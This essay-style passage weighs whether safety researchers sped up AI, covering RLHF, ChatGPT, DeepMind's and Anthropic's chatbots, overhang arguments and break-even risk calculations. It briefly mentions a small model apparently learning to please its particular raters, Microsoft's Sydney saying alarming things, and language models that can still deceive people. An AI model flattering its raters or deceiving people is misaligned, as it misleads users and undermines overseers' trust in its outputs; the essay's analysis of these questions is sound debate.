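ChatGPT is the third example. It grew out of WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Several safety researchers had joined the WebGPT project because they hoped such a model would be more honest. Someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many billions of dollars of investment followed.

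People who worried about AI also helped build the chatbots at the other two companies. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to the first two GPT models because they thought an AI would have to learn by acting in a real or simulated world. Irving moved there from OpenAI and told his new colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. By late 2022 all three companies had a chatbot.

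### How much did human feedback matter?

Christiano (2023) defended his work on human feedback in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that human feedback had little to do with ChatGPT's success, because language models had improved a great deal since GPT-3 without most people noticing, and ChatGPT gave people a free and easy way to find out. He thought OpenAI would have got much the same reaction if it had trained the model only on examples of good conversations. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, which he thought would still put him among the 100 people who had sped it up the most.

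Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, which Christiano at first considered far too high. They were defining investment differently. Habryka was including everything that companies like Google spent on AI, perhaps $200–500 billion a year in total, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2–5% on that. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building AGI. He was also worried that Google and Microsoft would now race each other, which a figure in weeks doesn't capture.

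Ngo finds Christiano's defence suspect and cites one of OpenAI's own results against it. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size. As Ngo reads the paper, the larger model had learned from example answers, the substitute that Christiano said would have worked. But Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, suggested that the small model may have learned to please the particular people who rated its answers. Ngo conceded that this could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

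Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, is further evidence. Microsoft seems to have released it early in 2023 without training it on human feedback, and it soon said such alarming things that Habryka called it economically unviable. But Microsoft may simply have trained it badly, since Sydney often repeated itself and better models without human feedback did not. Overall, the evidence suggests that human feedback mattered more than Christiano allowed, especially for stopping a chatbot from embarrassing the company that released it. We still can't tell from this how long companies would have taken to adopt it without him.

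Christiano thought somebody else would have done the work, and suggested John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if anyone had argued forcefully that the work would speed up AI. He wanted an example of a company with no ties to safety researchers that had built the same kind of system, but there was no clear example. Anthropic's staff had come largely from OpenAI, and Irving led Sparrow at DeepMind.

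Ngo makes the same point about ChatGPT as a whole. People justified working on it by saying that someone else would otherwise do it, but that would most likely have been another group worried about AI. Suppose three companies with safety-minded staff are ready to launch a chatbot in January, March and May, and the first company without such staff will be ready the following March. The January launch brings chatbots forward by only two months, and the other two launches make no difference. If all three companies held back, chatbots would arrive fourteen months later. So each person can be right that their own work mattered little, even though the movement as a whole mattered a great deal. Ngo credits Anthropic for holding back its chatbot in 2022, but this achieved little because OpenAI went ahead.

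### What would have happened anyway

AI would have advanced quickly without any of these people. SIAI and FHI had no part in Hinton's breakthrough of 2012, which came in a contest where programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. His team's neural network had the right answer among its top five guesses for about 85% of the pictures, compared with about 74% for the runner-up. The team trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

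The video game market funded decades of improvement in graphics processors, which suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. In 2007, Nvidia made its chips much easier to use for other kinds of computing. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to try an idea. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $8 million today will cost $1 million in six years. This is why Ngo disagrees with the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote that large language models could only have come from OpenAI.

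Google was also investing heavily before it bought DeepMind. It started its own neural network team, Google Brain, in 2011 and hired Hinton and his students after the contest. It later designed its own chips for neural networks. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the network design that all the GPT models use. By 2021 Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, but didn't offer it to the public. Two of LaMDA's engineers left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to everyone in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. So a popular chatbot would probably have appeared soon whatever OpenAI did.

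Companies outside the movement have also caught up quickly. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, cites an index of AI capabilities on which Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, had never accepted the movement's warnings. But Meta was following OpenAI's approach, and it is much easier to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a bigger model after someone else has proved that bigger models are better. Meta's success is good evidence that OpenAI's lead was short, but weaker evidence that Meta would have taken the same approach just as early.

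The number of people involved suggests a small effect. In 2023 *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared about 100,000 researchers working on capabilities with about 300 working on technical alignment. If everyone had contributed equally, the safety researchers could have accounted for only about 0.3% of progress. But people don't contribute equally, and a small group can have more influence than a large one if it is early to believe something true and valuable. A few of these 300 were working on the most important models in the world. Ngo recalls that around 2019 almost nobody at DeepMind except Shane Legg took seriously the idea that making such models bigger might soon lead to AGI.

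One of Ngo's critics suggested that the whole safety community had sped up AI by at most 24 to 48 months. This estimate includes the effect of founding the companies, so it is compatible with Christiano's much smaller figures for his own work and for ChatGPT. The likely figure is well below that limit. If DeepMind had started a year later, AI as a whole would not have fallen a year behind, since Hinton, Google and the chipmakers would have carried on. Others were less likely to make OpenAI's early bet on scaling, because Google had the means to make it first and chose not to. A total of one or two years seems plausible, but this is a guess, and six months or three years would be hard to rule out.

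### Was there a better option?

A reader of Ngo's earlier essay on the movement's history gave a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. A researcher can measure within days whether a model has become better at a task, and a company will pay for the improvement, but nobody knows how to measure whether a future superintelligence will be safe. So if a movement persuades talented people that AI is the most important technology in history, some of them will make it more powerful, even if they set out to make it safer. The reader doubted that any available plan would have produced a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities.

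This explanation makes the researchers look less foolish, but it doesn't make their work less harmful. If the outcome was so predictable, the movement should have been more careful about drawing people into AI at all. Some people did hold back their research. MIRI kept much of its later work private. A researcher known as Janus discovered that language models reason better if they write out their steps, more than a year before this became widely known, and didn't publicise it. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed several similar ideas in early 2023 and wrote nothing about them. A member told Ngo that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that the group had struggled to keep staff and raise money. Any judgment of the movement should take this restraint into account, because withheld research is harder to count than published research.

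More ambitious alternatives might have been out of reach. The movement helped start AI companies, but it may never have had enough influence to stop them. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* considers a joint commitment by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to stop training stronger models once their models reached a dangerous level on a shared test. The companies instead wrote separate policies with different thresholds. Safety-minded staff lost most of their political battles inside OpenAI, and by 2025 any agreement would also have had to cover Meta and xAI.

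### What the movement gets in return

In 2026 people in the field also debated whether field building, often called "capacity building", had done more harm than good. One side argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count among its results, the harm so far might well outweigh everything else. Defenders replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with the wider concern about catastrophic risk. Without the movement, they said, there would have been less alignment research, fewer people ready to advise governments, and no long public record of people taking the danger seriously before it was profitable to do so. They also doubted that people would have used the extra time well if AI had developed more slowly, and expected the same risks to arrive later with less warning.

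Counterfactuals should be applied equally to the movement's harms and benefits. If Google would have built large language models eventually, ordinary people and governments would also have begun to worry about them eventually. Polls suggest that the arrival of ChatGPT raised public concern far more than Bostrom's book had. The movement therefore deserves neither full credit for the concern nor full blame for the technology. Some participants in the debate preferred to judge each kind of field building separately. They much preferred programmes that helped people understand what was going on to ones that sent recruits to places where they would be rewarded for building more powerful AI.

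The movement may also have changed which kind of AI came first. At DeepMind, a small team that Legg had founded was developing a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which agents would learn to be intelligent by hunting and eating one another. Nothing seems to have come of it, but an AI developed this way might have had little in common with people, whereas language models learn from human writing. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values, and training on vast amounts of text changed the problem. If safety researchers helped language models develop ahead of something like Gaia, the benefit could be large.

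Ngo doubts that these researchers really preferred language models because they thought reinforcement learning was dangerous, since they went on to pioneer reinforcement learning on language models. He is right that this looks inconsistent, though training a model briefly on human preferences is very different from training it from scratch in a simulated environment. Whatever their reasons, their preference still counts as a benefit if language models really are safer. But language models can still deceive people, and companies now train them heavily with reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, which may erode whatever they learned from human writing.

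Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can oversee AI systems, gave Ngo the most careful reply. He agreed much alignment research had made AI more valuable commercially, but he thought this was unavoidable, since many of the worst faults of AI products are alignment faults. He also thought things could be much worse, because today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words people can check. Marks said he would change his career if Ngo could show that the harm outweighed such benefits, but he didn't think Ngo had tried to measure them.

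Safety and capability are hard to measure separately, partly because they overlap so much. In the comments on Ngo's essay, researchers who had tested many supposed measures of safety reported that about half of them, including measures of how well a model satisfies human preferences, mostly tracked the model's general capability. A company can therefore report steady progress on safety when it has only made its model more capable.

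### How much safety would make up for the lost time

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would need to know. Suppose that each extra year of preparation before the arrival of dangerous AI lowers the risk of catastrophe by *d* percentage points, and that the movement brought its arrival forward by *y* years. The lost time then raised the risk by *d* × *y* points. The movement did more good than harm only if its other effects lowered the risk by more than that. The table gives this break-even point for several values of *y*, with three guesses at *d*:

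| How far AI came forward (*y*) | If a year is worth 0.5 points | If a year is worth 2 points | If a year is worth 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks (Christiano's highest figure for ChatGPT) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 16 weeks (Habryka's highest figure for ChatGPT) | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 years (upper limit for the whole community) | 2 | 8 | 20 |

For example, if *y* is one year and *d* is 2, the movement had to cut the risk from 20% to below 18% to be worthwhile. That seems achievable for a field that has trained most of the world's alignment researchers. A cut of 20 percentage points, the figure in the bottom right corner, is larger than many people's estimate of the entire risk.

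Nobody knows any of the three quantities. Estimates of *y* range from weeks to years, partly because people are asking about different things. The movement's safety gains are even harder to estimate, since there is no record of how likely a catastrophe was if it hasn't happened. *d* depends on what people would have done with the extra time. Christiano believes that most of the useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. On that view, an extra year would be worth a lot just before dangerous AI arrives but was worth little in 2015.

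Some safety researchers argued that speeding up AI early would slow it down later. They were worried about an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources, such as cheap chips, that would let AI improve very suddenly once somebody decided to use them. Suppose that early acceleration removes two years worth 1 point each but lengthens the final, most dangerous period by three months, when a year is worth 8 points. The loss and the gain are both 2 points, so the acceleration does no net harm.

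Ngo thinks the overhang argument was mostly an excuse. Each person assumed that some other factor would limit progress later, while other safety researchers found reasons to speed up that factor too. ChatGPT also brought in money to build more chips. Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If early excitement makes computing power grow faster just when AI becomes dangerous, the movement loses time in the final period as well as before it. One reader who had found the overhang argument extremely convincing told Ngo that recent events had counted against it. Another defended a narrower version, in which progress at any given level of capability is still slower if AI reaches that level when there are fewer chips. That may be true, but it is much less comforting if the number of chips is growing as fast as it is now.

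The result also depends on what we compare the movement with. Suppose that without it, the world would have had 20 years to prepare and would have cut the risk by half a point a year, or 10 points in all. With the movement, the world has three fewer years but cuts the risk by a full point in each of the remaining 17, or 17 points in all. The movement has then lowered the risk by 7 points compared with having no movement. If it had done the same safety work without speeding up AI, the world would have had all 20 years and cut the risk by 20 points, so the speedup added 3 points of risk.

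Much of the argument between Ngo and his readers is about whether to compare the movement's results with what would have happened without it or with what it could have done instead. One of them said it was misleading to accuse the movement of achieving the opposite of its goals unless alignment would have been in a better state without it. Another answered that the fair comparison was with obvious alternatives, such as doing safety research and leaving capabilities to others. Donors who want to know whether early gifts did good should make the first comparison, and people deciding what to do next should make the second.

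### Who answers for choices made after 2015

Ngo's three examples all date from 2017 or later. SIAI's donors funded none of them, and most of its staff were not involved. They can be responsible only through the people they influenced and the ideas they helped spread.

MacAskill's measure is of influence rather than blame, so it counts everything that an action makes more likely, including what other people freely choose to do, as long as somebody could have given it a probability at the time. A donor in 2008 couldn't have predicted ChatGPT, but could easily have seen that telling clever people about the enormous power of AGI might lead some of them to build it, since SIAI was planning to build it too. Suppose such a donor saw a 10% chance that the movement would bring AGI forward by two years, with each year adding half a point to the risk. That would raise the risk by an expected 0.1 points.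 A 10% chance of creating a research field that later cut the risk by 2 points would reduce it by an expected 0.2 points, so the gift would still look worthwhile, though only half as good as it would if there were no chance of speeding up AGI.

The people who made the later decisions knew much more and had other options. Scott Alexander published his objection to OpenAI within a week of its launch, so its safety researchers had been warned. Ngo singles out Christiano as the most influential of them, and says he can't find any public criticism Christiano made of OpenAI while working there. Ngo adds that he did no better himself. The safety researchers could have refused to work on particular projects, or left sooner and said why. Responsibility for ChatGPT therefore lies mainly with people at OpenAI in 2022, and much less with whoever got them interested in AI ten years earlier.

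Ngo's history also suggests that the reasoning he objects to mostly came later. He doesn't think MIRI chose its projects by asking whether they would help alignment more than capabilities. He thinks that test became important as effective altruists entered the field and justified their work by its expected consequences, and that this made it easier to find a respectable argument for almost anything. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did take one dangerous idea from the early movement, which was that careful people should build AGI before careless ones do.

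Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010 is the early act that is hardest to excuse. The harm from the essays and *Superintelligence* came from what a few readers decided to do. But Hassabis and Legg wanted Thiel's money to build AGI, so Yudkowsky could have known, even without foreseeing language models, that he might be helping to bring a dangerous AGI closer.
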